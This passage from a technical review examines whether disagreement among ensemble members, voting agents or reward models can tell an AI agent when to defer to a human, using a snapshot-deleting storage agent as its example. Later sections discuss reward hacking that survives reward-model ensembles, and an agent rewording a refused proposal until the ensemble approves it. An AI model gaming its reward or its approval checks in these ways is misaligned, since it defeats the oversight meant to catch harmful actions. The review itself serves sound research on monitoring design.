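This calculation fails if the models have influenced one another. Three votes that all copy one answer count as a single vote, so the odds are still 4 to 1. Lin and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues (2026) correct for this by testing whether each agent would have voted differently without seeing the others' messages, and giving less weight to votes that change. A simpler approach for a storage agent is to collect every member's judgment before any of them sees another's answer.

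Counting votes also leaves out the reasons behind them. One member might approve deleting the snapshot because a second copy exists, and another because the records are worthless. Their different reasons suggest that at least one fact needs checking, even though both approved. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) uses such differences in content moderation. It sorts cases into four groups by whether a panel of agents reaches the same conclusion and whether the agents give similar justifications. On its test set, this was better at identifying the items that human annotators disagreed about than scores based only on the amount of disagreement or on the agents' outputs.

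Agents may still get an item right when annotators disagree on it, so the result doesn't measure how many errors a reviewer would catch per question. The paper proposes a study with human reviewers to measure decision quality, workload and review time, and recommends testing panels of genuinely different models.

### Uncertainty over a whole run

Most of these experiments score one answer or one step at a time, whereas Lin and colleagues set out to assess uncertainty over an agent's complete run. They classified 120 papers by the source of uncertainty, how the method estimates or uses it, and the stage of the agent's work at which it applies. The sources include epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, as well as unreliable tools, errors that accumulate over several steps, and mistaken agreement between agents.

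Sampling is common in this literature, but mostly for document retrieval. Eighteen papers combine sampling with retrieval, four with planning and two with tool use. Ensembles and related Bayesian methods are rarer, with five papers on retrieval and one each on planning and tool use. There is therefore much less evidence about disagreement over actions than the general literature on language-model uncertainty might suggest. Part of the reason may be that drawing k samples takes about k times as much computation at every step.

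Reliable confidence at each step doesn't guarantee reliable confidence in the whole task. Lin and colleagues show this with an agent whose two steps depend on the same coin toss. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50 per cent is correct for each. Multiplying the two figures gives 25 per cent, but the task as a whole succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 25 per cent and the task always fails. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between them,

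P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

If two steps each succeed 90 per cent of the time, both succeed 81 per cent of the time when they are independent and 85.5 per cent of the time when their correlation is 0.5.

Lin and colleagues therefore propose checking an agent's confidence in the whole task at several checkpoints during the run. They build on the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the difference between confidence and actual success:

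ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · | success rate in group b − mean confidence in group b |

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and n is the total. Mixing early and late checkpoints can hide calibration errors. Suppose an agent states 70 per cent confidence at step 10 in 100 runs and at step 40 in another 100, and 80 of the first 100 runs succeed but only 60 of the second. Overall, 140 of 200 runs succeed, so the agent seems perfectly calibrated, although it is underconfident at step 10 and overconfident at step 40.

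Three experiments tested this on four models, with runs of up to 50 steps. Combining the checkpoints did hide overconfidence that appeared late. The agents' stated confidence also didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. This is evidence against having agents decide when to ask by rating their own chances, but it doesn't show that disagreement between different models would work better.

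### How an early mistake produces agreement

At each step, a language model reads a record of what has happened so far, including its own earlier statements. Suppose that at step 3 a storage agent reads an ambiguous backup index, and the model has a 70 per cent chance of concluding that a second copy of the snapshot exists and a 30 per cent chance of concluding that it doesn't. Five samples at this point would disagree 83 per cent of the time. If the agent instead takes one sample and writes "second copy confirmed" in its notes, those words will be in the input for every sample at step 9. All five samples may then approve deleting the snapshot, and the disagreement score will be close to zero.

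Lin and colleagues cite evidence that a model may keep defending an early false claim that it can identify as false when given the claim alone. Stored memories carry a similar risk, since an agent can save a guess and later retrieve it as a fact unless it also saves its confidence in the guess.

Their measurements support part of this account. In ALFWorld, both models they tested were more likely to succeed at a step if all the earlier steps had succeeded. In chains of questions, they found a correlation between errors in only one of four conditions, where the reasoning shared a context. That correlation was small, and its confidence interval barely excluded zero. These results show that errors can cluster within a run, but they don't measure how often later samples agree on a mistake.

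Agreement doesn't always increase after a mistake. In ReDAct, the small model became less certain as a run went wrong, perhaps because feedback from ALFWorld kept showing that its actions weren't working. An agent that deletes a snapshot gets no such feedback until somebody needs the records.

A designer can measure disagreement when a fact first enters the record as well as just before a risky action. The members can also judge that action from the original tool outputs, without seeing the agent's notes. In the storage example, they would then read the ambiguous index for themselves and could disagree again at step 9. If the index is out of date, all the members may read the same wrong entry the same way, so a member has to check the backup server directly.

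## What a disagreement score measures

When a question has one right answer, y, disagreement is a component of the members' error. Write vₘ for member m's estimate and v̄ for the mean of all M estimates. Then

(1/M) Σₘ (vₘ − y)² = (v̄ − y)² + (1/M) Σₘ (vₘ − v̄)²

The left side is the members' average squared error. The right side is the squared error of their mean estimate plus the variance of their estimates, and this variance is a disagreement score. The five snapshot estimates have a variance of 1.26, so the members' average squared error is at least 1.26 whatever the deletion's true value. A low variance does not mean the error is small. If all five members value a deletion at 0.8 and its true value is −9, the variance is 0 and the squared error is 96.

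An agent that acts whenever the disagreement score is low relies on its ensemble members disagreeing wherever the training data left the answer open. Researchers have reached opposing conclusions about whether they do, which depends on how the members were trained.

### Data that never settle the answer

In the preprint *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) argues that disagreement reflects the training procedure and not what the ensemble members have yet to learn. The argument starts with an example in which all the training data come from region A, where each label is a fair coin toss. In region B, every label equals one hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to predict a label in region B.

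The tagged snapshot is a similar case, because the agent's record contains only deletions of untagged snapshots. The company's rule about tags is the hidden bit. The agent could learn the rule from one answer about a tagged snapshot, but not from any number of further deletions of untagged ones.

The uncertainty about a label in region B is 1 bit. By the usual measure, mutual information, all of it is epistemic, because anyone who knew the hidden bit could predict the label with certainty. But many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove, and no amount of data from region A removes any of this uncertainty. Young proves that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both the measure and the definition, and proposes dividing epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere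 would reduce. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci had already argued, in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, that popular definitions of the two kinds contradict each other, and Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) had suggested, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, that two categories are too few for all the quantities researchers want to discuss.

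A real record may contain a few cases from region B, but they help only if there are enough of them. Suppose 1 training case in 10,000 comes from region B, and labels there match the hidden bit 90 per cent of the time. Young's bound then implies that at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty remains after 7,800 training cases.

More data from the familiar region can increase epistemic uncertainty. In a second example, the task is to predict a curve just outside the range of the training points, and one of two hidden settings determines how strongly the curve varies. As the number of training points rose from 2 to 32, the calculated epistemic uncertainty rose by about a quarter. The extra points sharpened the prediction under each setting, which made the two predictions easier to tell apart.

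Young offers a statistical test for uncertainty that more of the same data cannot reduce. The test ruled out this kind of uncertainty in all ten runs on a problem where more data helped, and in none of the ten runs on a problem where more data did not help. But it requires a list of the possible hidden settings, which a designer rarely has.

Deferring to a human can supply the missing data, since the human's answer about a tagged snapshot is an observation from region B. But the agent gets that answer only if something prompts it to ask.

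### How training determines the score

Young proves two results about ensembles, each for a different kind of training. One concerns models trained on many related tasks, such as models that learn from examples in their prompt. Such training can determine a single best prediction for each input. In the two-region example, that prediction is 50 per cent for someone who doesn't know the hidden bit. Every ensemble member learns to give that answer, so disagreement falls to zero while the epistemic uncertainty stays the same.

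Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks, again with labels that match the hidden bit 90 per cent of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368, using natural logarithms. Averaged over ten repeats, the ensembles' disagreement score fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. Even the early score mostly reflected the networks' random starting parameters.

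However, the members in this experiment all predicted close to 50 per cent, so they were unsure rather than confidently wrong. The entropy of their averaged prediction was therefore close to 1 bit. An agent that monitored this total entropy would ask a human, while one that monitored only disagreement would act without asking. This is a good reason to count the doubt that all the members share as well as their disagreement.

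Young's other result concerns models that can fit the training data perfectly in many ways, which is closer to a deep ensemble trained on one dataset. It covers linear models with more weights than training examples. Training adjusts only the combinations of weights that the examples depend on, and leaves the rest at their random starting values. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of α, the variance of the members' predictions for a new case x is

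α² ‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of x that no combination of training examples covers. For instance, suppose each member values a snapshot by adding a weight for its age to a weight for its tag, if it has one. A record of untagged snapshots determines the weight for age but leaves the weight for the tag at its starting value. With α = 0.01, the members agree almost perfectly about a tagged snapshot, and with α = 1 they differ widely. The evidence about tags is the same in both cases, and only a setting in the training code has changed.

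If prior beliefs about each weight have a standard deviation of τ, the correct variance is τ²‖Px‖², so the ensemble's variance, α²‖Px‖², is (α/τ)² times the correct value. When Young trained ensembles of 256 linear models with 60 weights each on 20 examples, their variances matched the formula for the ensemble's variance with a median error of 1.9 per cent. With τ = 1 and α between about 0.03 and 10, the ensembles' variances ranged from a thousandth of the correct value to a hundred times it.

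The ensemble can still be useful for deferral because the two formulas differ only by a constant factor, so it ranks new cases correctly. A designer could correct the scale by calibrating the threshold, but only on cases that the training data don't cover, because the members agree exactly on all the others. The ranking is correct only if prior beliefs treat all weights alike. If the designer already knows that tags don't matter, the correct variance for a tagged snapshot is zero, and the disagreement is a false alarm.

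Young's experiments used very small models and artificial data. Young expects practical ensembles to fall between the two kinds of training, but did not test one.

### The case for deep ensembles

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a more favourable account. They also measure epistemic uncertainty as mutual information, and prove that with n training examples it is approximately

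(1/2n) Σₖ σₖ² / pₖ

Here pₖ is the true probability of outcome k, and σₖ²/n is the variance of the model's estimate of that probability. Ten times as much data therefore cuts that variance to a tenth.

Jain and Bates then consider a bootstrap ensemble, whose members train on randomly reweighted versions of the data. They prove that the ratio between its disagreement score and the true mutual information approaches 1 as the dataset grows. Part of the score comes from reweighting the data and part from the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. A deep ensemble varies only the seed.

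To compare these parts, the researchers trained a deep ensemble on each of four datasets and more ensembles on reweighted copies of each dataset. They used ten networks per ensemble and ten copies per dataset, except for ImageNet, where they used four of each. The ratios in the table are slopes of fitted lines, and the last column shows how similarly the deep ensemble and the seed part rank the test cases.

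| Dataset | Reweighting part relative to seed part | Deep ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| AG News (articles) | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The seed contributed more than the reweighting on every dataset, and the deep ensemble's score was close to the seed's contribution. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work well because they capture most of an estimate that is correct in the limit.

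However, the theorem applies to the bootstrap ensemble and assumes that training finds the single best set of parameters. If training did that for these networks, the seed would make no difference and a deep ensemble's score would be zero. The seed has a large effect, so the networks don't meet the assumption, and the theorem can't establish that the part of the score due to the seed measures epistemic uncertainty. The experiments also compare ensemble scores only with each other, not with the models' errors or a known amount of uncertainty.

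The two accounts differ mainly in whether they assume identifiability, meaning that enough training data would reveal the correct parameters. Jain and Bates assume it, although they concede that it is doubtful for deep networks, while Young's two-region example rules it out by design. The theorems don't contradict each other, because epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero as data accumulate if the parameters are identifiable, but some can remain forever if they aren't. Both accounts assume a form of realizability. Jain and Bates assume that the model class contains the truth, and Young's proof about falling disagreement assumes that it contains the best possible prediction.

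A storage agent's routine deletions are closer to the conditions of Jain and Bates. The tagged snapshot, where the agent needs a warning more, is closer to Young's example.

### Disagreement and error in changing conditions

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, reports that deep ensembles consistently did better than approximate Bayesian methods in several benchmarks, including at detecting unfamiliar inputs, though their advantage narrows once the individual members are well calibrated. These results make ensembles a strong choice among the available methods, but a designer also needs to know whether disagreement rises with error.

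It did in a study of El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cool phases of a climate cycle in the tropical Pacific. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) trained networks to predict, from three months of simulated ocean and wind data, which of four states the cycle would be in for each of the next 24 months. They trained three ensembles of 100 networks each, on data from 1850 to 1949, 2024 or 2098, and tested them on separate runs of the same climate model.

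As the simulated climate warmed, the networks' errors grew, and from about 2040 their disagreement grew too. Both increased more in the two ensembles that had not trained on the later climate, which suggests that the disagreement reflected gaps in what the networks had learned.

Disagreement measures how much better the averaged prediction does than the average member, as in the equation at the start of this section. McAfee and Barnes caution that it does not predict how large the errors will be. Errors grew most for forecasts that started in La Niña conditions, but disagreement grew by similar amounts from every starting condition.

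How well disagreement predicts an agent's errors can depend on the agent's own actions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) examined five networks that predict what will follow an action. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 in conditions produced by a policy trained for the task, but 0.027 in conditions produced by random actions. Adding a measure of how close each case was to the training data improved the ranking of errors. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that the members of some ensembles don't disagree more even when errors grow.

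### Separating missing knowledge from chance

Reading disagreement as epistemic uncertainty is only useful if the rest of the total uncertainty comes from chance. The El Niño study estimated chance from the average entropy of the members' predictions. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, this estimate fell slightly as the climate changed, meaning the networks became slightly more confident in unfamiliar conditions while their predictions got worse. Disagreement gave the better warning in this study, but shared doubt did in Young's experiment with eight networks. An agent that monitors both signals is safer than one that relies on either alone.

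*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) shows that the entropy score responds more to conflict than to ignorance. Suppose the members of an ensemble give estimates of the chance that a deletion is harmless, spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. This spread commonly represents having no information, but its disagreement score is only 0.28 bits, and the formula attributes the remaining 0.72 bits of uncertainty to chance. If half the members instead say 0 per cent and half say 100 per cent, the score is 1 bit, even though the ensemble has narrowed the possibilities to two. An agent with a threshold of 0.5 bits would ask a human in the second case but not in the first.

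Their experiments with image classifiers showed similar problems. In three of four tests, the estimate of how much chance a task involves fell as the training set grew, although the true amount doesn't depend on how many examples a model has seen. When the researchers reduced the images to as few as 3 by 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed while disagreement in the deep ensembles stayed low and nearly flat. The split between the two kinds of uncertainty also depended on the method. When the test images showed shapes unlike any in training, both estimates rose for a deep ensemble, while almost all of the increase was in epistemic uncertainty for a method based on a single network.

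*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) studies predictors that learn to output their own epistemic uncertainty. The paper points out that the data contain no true value for this uncertainty, so training has nothing to compare the output with. In one simulation, a predictor estimated a coin's bias from repeated tosses. A setting, λ, controlled the penalty for moving away from complete ignorance. The table shows the reported uncertainty for a fair coin, on a scale from 0 (certainty) to 9.97 (no information).

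| λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

The predictor's output indicates complete certainty after ten tosses with the smallest λ in the table, and considerable uncertainty after 100,000 tosses with the largest. These predictors aren't ensembles, but λ has much the same effect as α in Young's linear models, because both are training choices that set the size of the score.

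How disagreement is classified depends on how the designer uses the models. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) explains that disagreement counts as epistemic when the designer intends to use one of the models but is unsure which. If the designer uses the averaged prediction instead, the same disagreement becomes part of that prediction's entropy. This classification does not determine whether a human should see the case.

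### Why members disagree about acceptable actions

The equation at the start of this section assumes one right answer, but many choices have several. For example, the robot that can steer 10 degrees to either side of a post has two. Suppose the post is 5 metres ahead, the robot must pass at least 0.5 metres from its centre, and two ensemble members propose each direction. All four proposals are safe, because both routes pass about 0.9 metres from the centre. Now suppose another ensemble, whose training was less useful, proposes 1 degree left, 0, 0 and 1 degree right. Its members disagree less, but all four proposals are unsafe because they pass within 0.1 metres of the centre.

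| Proposals (degrees) | Variance | Result of each proposal | Result of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10, −10, 10, 10 | 100 | safe | hits the post |
| −1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | hits the post | hits the post |

The variance is 200 times as high for the safe proposals. With a threshold of 10, the robot would ask for help with the safe proposals and drive into the post with the other set. It would also learn little from asking, because an answer of "left" doesn't show that going right is wrong.

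The robot should pick one member's proposal instead of averaging them all, and have the other members predict its outcome. If they all predict a safe passage, the robot can go ahead. Alternatively, each member can output probabilities for several routes instead of a single angle. If every member gives left and right 50 per cent each, the entropy score is zero, and the robot can choose either. This works only if the members have learned that both routes are acceptable and are not all just guessing.

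Noisy training labels can also cause false alarms. Suppose a record contains 200 decisions about old log files, which staff approved for deletion half the time with no pattern, and 200 about temporary files, which they approved 95 per cent of the time. Estimates of the approval rate from reweighted data would have a standard deviation of about 0.035 for the log files and 0.015 for the temporary files, so a score based on standard deviation would be more than twice as high for the log files. Yet the agent has the same number of examples of each, and more knowledge would not make the staff's decisions about log files predictable.

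The entropy score avoids this problem, at least in a case this simple. In Jain and Bates's formula, the noise in the estimate cancels against the probabilities, leaving 1/(2n), or 0.0025, for both kinds of file. This fits the image experiments of Wimmer and colleagues, in which entropy-based disagreement mostly stayed the same when the inputs were noisier.

Ensemble members may also disagree about an amount that doesn't affect the choice, but the three-way rule already prevents these false alarms.

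### Testing the score on the agent's own cases

A disagreement score is useful for deferral if it ranks wrong actions above right ones on the cases the agent will meet. A designer can test this without settling what kind of uncertainty the score measures. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that replace engineering simulations, likewise concludes that only a test can show whether ensemble members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

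The ReDAct tests address this question by measuring the probability that a wrong action scores higher than a right one. Suppose two wrong actions score 1.1 and 0.1, and three right ones score 0.05, 0.2 and 0.6. The wrong action scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the result is 0.67. Random scores would average 0.5. Doubling every score would not change the result, so an ensemble whose scores are on the wrong scale can still do well on this measure.

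The test cases need to include actions that the agent took without asking, because otherwise the designer won't see the errors that the score failed to flag. Errors are rare, so the test also needs many cases. By a standard approximation, a result of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.10 with 30 wrong actions among 1,000, and about 0.03 with 300 among 10,000.

The designer should compute the result separately for each kind of case, since a score can do well on routine deletions but no better than chance after a move to new servers. If the record contains no tagged snapshots, someone has to create test cases and label them. The designer can then train the agent on those labels, but needs to set some aside to test the retrained ensemble.

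The same test should cover signals that take less compute, such as one model's confidence, the entropy of the averaged prediction and the distance from the training data. Single-model scores did slightly better than a deep ensemble on Konuk and colleagues' tumour scans, and better than repeated samples in ReDAct. An ensemble is worth the extra compute only if it catches errors that these signals miss, without sending the human more questions than they can answer.

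## Errors that all members share

Disagreement fails to flag an error when every member of the ensemble makes the same mistake. How often this happens depends much less on the number of members than on whether their mistakes have a common cause.

Suppose five members each judge whether an action is safe, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 actions. Now suppose each member is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, but half of its errors occur in cases where something misleads all five. All five are then wrong at least once in 20 actions, which is at least 5,000 times as often.

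The table shows what this means for an agent that follows the majority through 10,000 actions.

| | Independent errors | Common cause in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Actions on which the majority is wrong | 86 | 513 |
| Of these, actions on which all five are wrong | 0.1 | 500 |

If the five members erred independently, at least one would dissent from almost every wrong majority, so an agent that asked a human whenever any member dissented would catch nearly all of them. When the common cause makes members err together, only one wrong majority in 40 has a dissenter. Doubling the ensemble to ten members would not remove any of the 500 shared errors.

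A disagreement score can't reveal errors that all members share, so someone has to check a random sample of the actions that all the members approved. If 5 per cent of those actions are wrong, checking 59 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks.

### Common causes

In the storage example, the members could share an error for several reasons:

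- **Data.** The company's record contains no tagged snapshots, so no member has seen one.
- **Labels.** Staff approved some harmful deletions without looking, and every member learned that such deletions are fine.
- **Pretrained base.** All the members are variants of one language model that wrongly associates the company's backup software with thirty days of copies, when the current version keeps seven.
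- **Architecture.** The network design cuts off long file paths, so no member receives the folder name that would have given the danger away.
- **Preference for simple rules.** Age predicts almost every past decision, so training settles on age in all five networks, much as it settled on brightness in the parable of the tanks.

Changing the random seed can affect which of two equally good rules a network learns, but it doesn't add a missing example, correct a wrong label or restore a truncated path.

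### Graph networks that barely disagree

A shared architecture can make an ensemble's members agree, as it does in graph networks. These networks process linked items, such as road sensors or the atoms in a molecule, and each layer combines an item's information with that of its neighbours. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* tested standard ensembles of five graph networks on eight datasets. In earlier work on images, ensembles typically gave the correct result about 20 per cent more probability than a single network did. On graphs, the gain was below 1 per cent for classification and usually about 5 per cent for numerical predictions, and ensembles of ten did no better.

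The members still agreed when the test data differed from the training data. The researchers trained networks on the sparsely connected parts of two graphs and tested them on the densest parts. The share of variation that the ensemble explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36 on the first graph, and its average precision fell from 0.62 to 0.47 on the second. The ensembles' advantage over a single network stayed below 3 per cent on the first graph and below 1 per cent on the second.

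On a traffic-speed task, the ensemble measured uncertainty worse than a baseline that gave every road the same average speed and the same uncertainty. On a measure that penalizes confident errors, where lower is better, the baseline scored 1.37, the ensemble 2.39, and a single graph network 2.51. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty here grew with distance from the training sensors, scored best at 0.98.

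The networks had not all learned the same weights. When the researchers averaged the members' weights into one network, it generally did worse than a single member, which suggests that different weights were computing nearly the same function. They trace this to the mixing of neighbours' information. If every member fits the training labels exactly, the total variance of their predictions is at most

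(ρ − E_min) / λ

Here ρ is an upper limit on the expected sum of squared differences between neighbours' predictions, taken over all links. E_min is the smallest such sum for predictions that fit the labels, and λ is larger when the unlabelled items are better connected to the labelled ones.

If three sensors are in a row and the outer two have training labels of 60 km/h, then E_min is 0 and λ is 2. If ρ is 8, the members' variance at the middle sensor is at most 4, so their standard deviation there is at most 2 km/h. The bound would be the same even if traffic at that sensor were moving at 20 km/h.

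The strength of the effect varies between graphs. The gain reached about 14 per cent on a dataset where neighbouring items tend to differ, which fits the theory. The bound applies only to predictions about individual items in a graph, so it has little bearing on ensembles of language models.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Errors overlap even between models from different companies, which seem a better source of independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly, using one collection of 349 models and another of 71, and found substantial agreement on which wrong answer to give. Two Llama models, one built on a relative of the other, chose the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. A model from Google and one from the company Writer did so 99.87 per cent of the time, although the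 researchers knew of no public link between the two.

More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A designer who picks the five most accurate models for an ensemble therefore loses some of the independence that was the reason for using five. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extends this concern to models that evaluate other models' work.

A majority vote corrects fewer errors when the models share them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If 15 models erred independently and were each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority would be wrong on only about 0.4 per cent of yes-or-no questions.

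The result is less discouraging for deferral than for voting. The majority was wrong on 15.7 per cent of the questions, but at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent, so some model had the correct answer in about nine-tenths of the cases where the majority was wrong. An agent that asked a human whenever any model dissented would have caught those errors. It would also have asked whenever the weakest of the 15 was wrong, which could mean asking about a large share of all questions.

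*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 exam questions with ten options each. All 37 were wrong on 160 questions. They all chose the same wrong answer on only one of these, and 36 of them did on six more. Unanimous errors were thus very rare, but few designers could afford to run 37 models before every action. The answer key may also be wrong for some of these seven questions, in which case the models' shared answer was correct.

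### Does disagreement shrink in larger models?

Kirsch (2024) reports in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that disagreement within an ensemble collapses as its members get larger. Kirsch proposes that a large network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones, and averages vary less than the things they average. If each network averaged 100 independent sub-models, the variance between networks would be a hundredth of the variance between sub-models, and disagreement would rarely cross a fixed threshold for deferral.

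Kirsch found that uncertainty collapsed in ensembles whose members were themselves ensembles, and found a similar collapse in wider versions of several image networks, including Vision Transformers. Splitting a large network into varied sub-models recovered some of the lost uncertainty, which fits the explanation that a large network acts like an ensemble of sub-models. However, splitting doesn't help with errors that the sub-models share. Members agree for a different reason in Young's theory, where they all learn the same best prediction from training on many related tasks.

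Large models don't always agree. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models from a two-billion-parameter language model, all in the same way, on about 50,000 human preferences. The ten gave widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman. Some of that spread may be harmless, since one model can score every answer to a prompt five points higher than another does and still rank the answers identically.

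Banerjee and Gopalan use the variance to make training more cautious, and prove that this lowers the risk of ending up with a worse policy than the original. Their proof treats each learned reward as the true reward plus random noise with a mean of zero. Under that assumption, averaging enough reward models would give the true reward, so the proof doesn't cover errors that all the models share.

### Searching for actions that every member overrates

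An agent that searches for actions with high ensemble ratings will find shared errors more often than it would by chance. Suppose one in 1,000 possible actions is harmful but rated excellent by all five members. An agent that proposes a single action will propose a harmful one of this kind 0.1 per cent of the time. If it generates 1,000 candidates and takes the highest-rated one, the probability rises to 63 per cent.

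Penalizing disagreement doesn't correct errors that all members share. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) compares two cautious ways of combining an ensemble's ratings. One takes the lowest rating, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, as in Hahami and colleagues' shortened formula. Both lower the ratings of actions on which the members differ, but an action that all of them overrate keeps its high rating. Coste and colleagues note that taking the lowest rating protects the system only if at least one member doesn't overestimate the reward.

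One study tested a plain mean and two more cautious ways of combining ratings from five reward models, each trained to imitate a much larger "gold" model that stood in for human judges. In one experiment, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and the system kept the one with the best rating. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles raised the gold score by about 30 per cent when the training labels were clean and by about 75 per cent when a quarter of them were wrong. Generating too many answers lowered the gold score for the plain mean when the labels were noisy, but never for the cautious methods.

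The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning, where the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, and its performance dropped noticeably.

These gains are evidence that members' individual errors matter and that an ensemble can filter them out. The design can't measure all the errors that members share, because the gold model supplied both the training labels and the final scores. Any mistake the reward models copied from it therefore counted as a success.

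Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models outperformed single ones but didn't eliminate reward hacking, some kinds of which survived because all the members had similar error patterns. They also found that a policy trained against one reward model might not improve according to another trained on the same data. A designer can therefore check for errors by keeping one member out of the search and comparing its ratings with the others'. This comparison will expose errors peculiar to the members in use, but not errors that the spare member shares.

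An agent that rewords or alters its proposal after each refusal until the ensemble approves is selecting for the ensemble's mistakes, even if nobody trained it to. The program can limit this by counting attempts and sending the task to a human after the second or third refusal.

### Agreement on the wrong aim

The errors so far concern facts or predictions. Members can also predict a harmful action's results correctly and still approve it, because they learned to value the wrong thing.

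For example, a company might train five value models on ratings from its storage team, who care about free space and user complaints. The agent proposes deleting old access logs. All five members correctly predict that this will free 200 gigabytes and that nobody will complain, and they rate the deletion at 0.9. The logs are also the only evidence of a break-in that the security team has yet to investigate. The disagreement score is zero, and the pessimistic and optimistic models would also approve the deletion, because the ratings don't account for security.

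More ratings from the same team would make the members more confident without correcting the errors they share. Using five different base models wouldn't correct those errors either if all five learned from the same ratings. If the ensemble is made of copies of the agent's own model, the copies also share whatever objective the agent has picked up, including one its developers didn't intend.

The direct remedy is to train members on the judgments of people with different responsibilities, such as a security officer and a lawyer. A member trained on the security officer's ratings could give the deletion a negative value, and the agent would ask a human. In its review of work on reward hacking, *UMM-RM* (2025) mentions research that emphasizes diversity in the reward signals themselves. The drawback is that the agent will keep asking about priorities. If security and storage staff value old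 logs differently, the members will disagree about every set of logs until someone in the company makes a rule. The person who answers also has to care about the neglected aim, because a storage operator might approve the deletion for the same reasons the members did.

### Ways to make members differ

Bootstrapping, which trains each member on a different resample of the data, helps most with rare cases that are in the record. If the record contains a single tagged snapshot, each resample has about a 63 per cent chance of including it. With five members, there is an 89 per cent chance that some are trained on that snapshot and others aren't, so they may disagree about the next tagged snapshot. If the record contains no tagged snapshots, no resample will either. Bootstrapping also makes the members less accurate. Coste and colleagues gave every reward model the full dataset because training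 on less data led to higher error and poorer results.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of reward models that were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared one pretrained network and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The separately pretrained ensembles generalized better, which is the most direct evidence that a shared base causes shared errors. Pretraining several large models is extremely expensive, though. Buying access to models from several developers costs less but brings back the overlap described above.

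Much of the later work on reward models has aimed at ensembles that need less computation. *UMM-RM* describes two such designs. One puts several small output layers on a single shared network, and the other gives each member its own small set of added parameters. The second worked better against reward hacking. A third approach averages the parameters of several reward models into one model, which can improve ratings in unfamiliar conditions but leaves no disagreement between members to measure. Designs that send each case to specialized parts of a network generally take more computation to run.

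With **random prior functions**, each member's output is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random network. The trainable part learns to cancel the random part on familiar cases, but not necessarily on unfamiliar ones, where the members disagree because their random parts differ. D'Angelo and Fortuin mention adding random functions among earlier attempts to give deep ensembles a Bayesian justification. The designer has to choose the size of the random functions, which scales the disagreement, as the size of the starting weights does in Young's linear models. A large setting will raise false alarms about cases that are new but harmless.

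**Penalties for similarity.** D'Angelo and Fortuin tested their method on two image tasks. It pushes ensemble members apart during training. The table compares a standard ensemble with one version of the method that pushes the members' predictions apart. The last two columns give the probability that an image from an unfamiliar dataset scores higher than an image from a familiar one.

| Task and ensemble | Accuracy | Detection by disagreement | Detection by total entropy |
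|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, standard | 91.1% | 0.975 | 0.958 |
| Clothing, pushed apart | 91.3% | 0.980 | 0.971 |
| Photographs, standard | 85.6% | 0.736 | 0.843 |
| Photographs, pushed apart | 84.9% | 0.758 | 0.791 |

On the harder photographs, accuracy fell and disagreement became a slightly better signal. The entropy of the averaged prediction became a much worse signal, but it was still a better detector than disagreement. Pushing apart the members' weights instead of their predictions did not improve detection by disagreement. The method compares predictions on batches of training data, so it doesn't directly make the members differ on cases that the training data lack.

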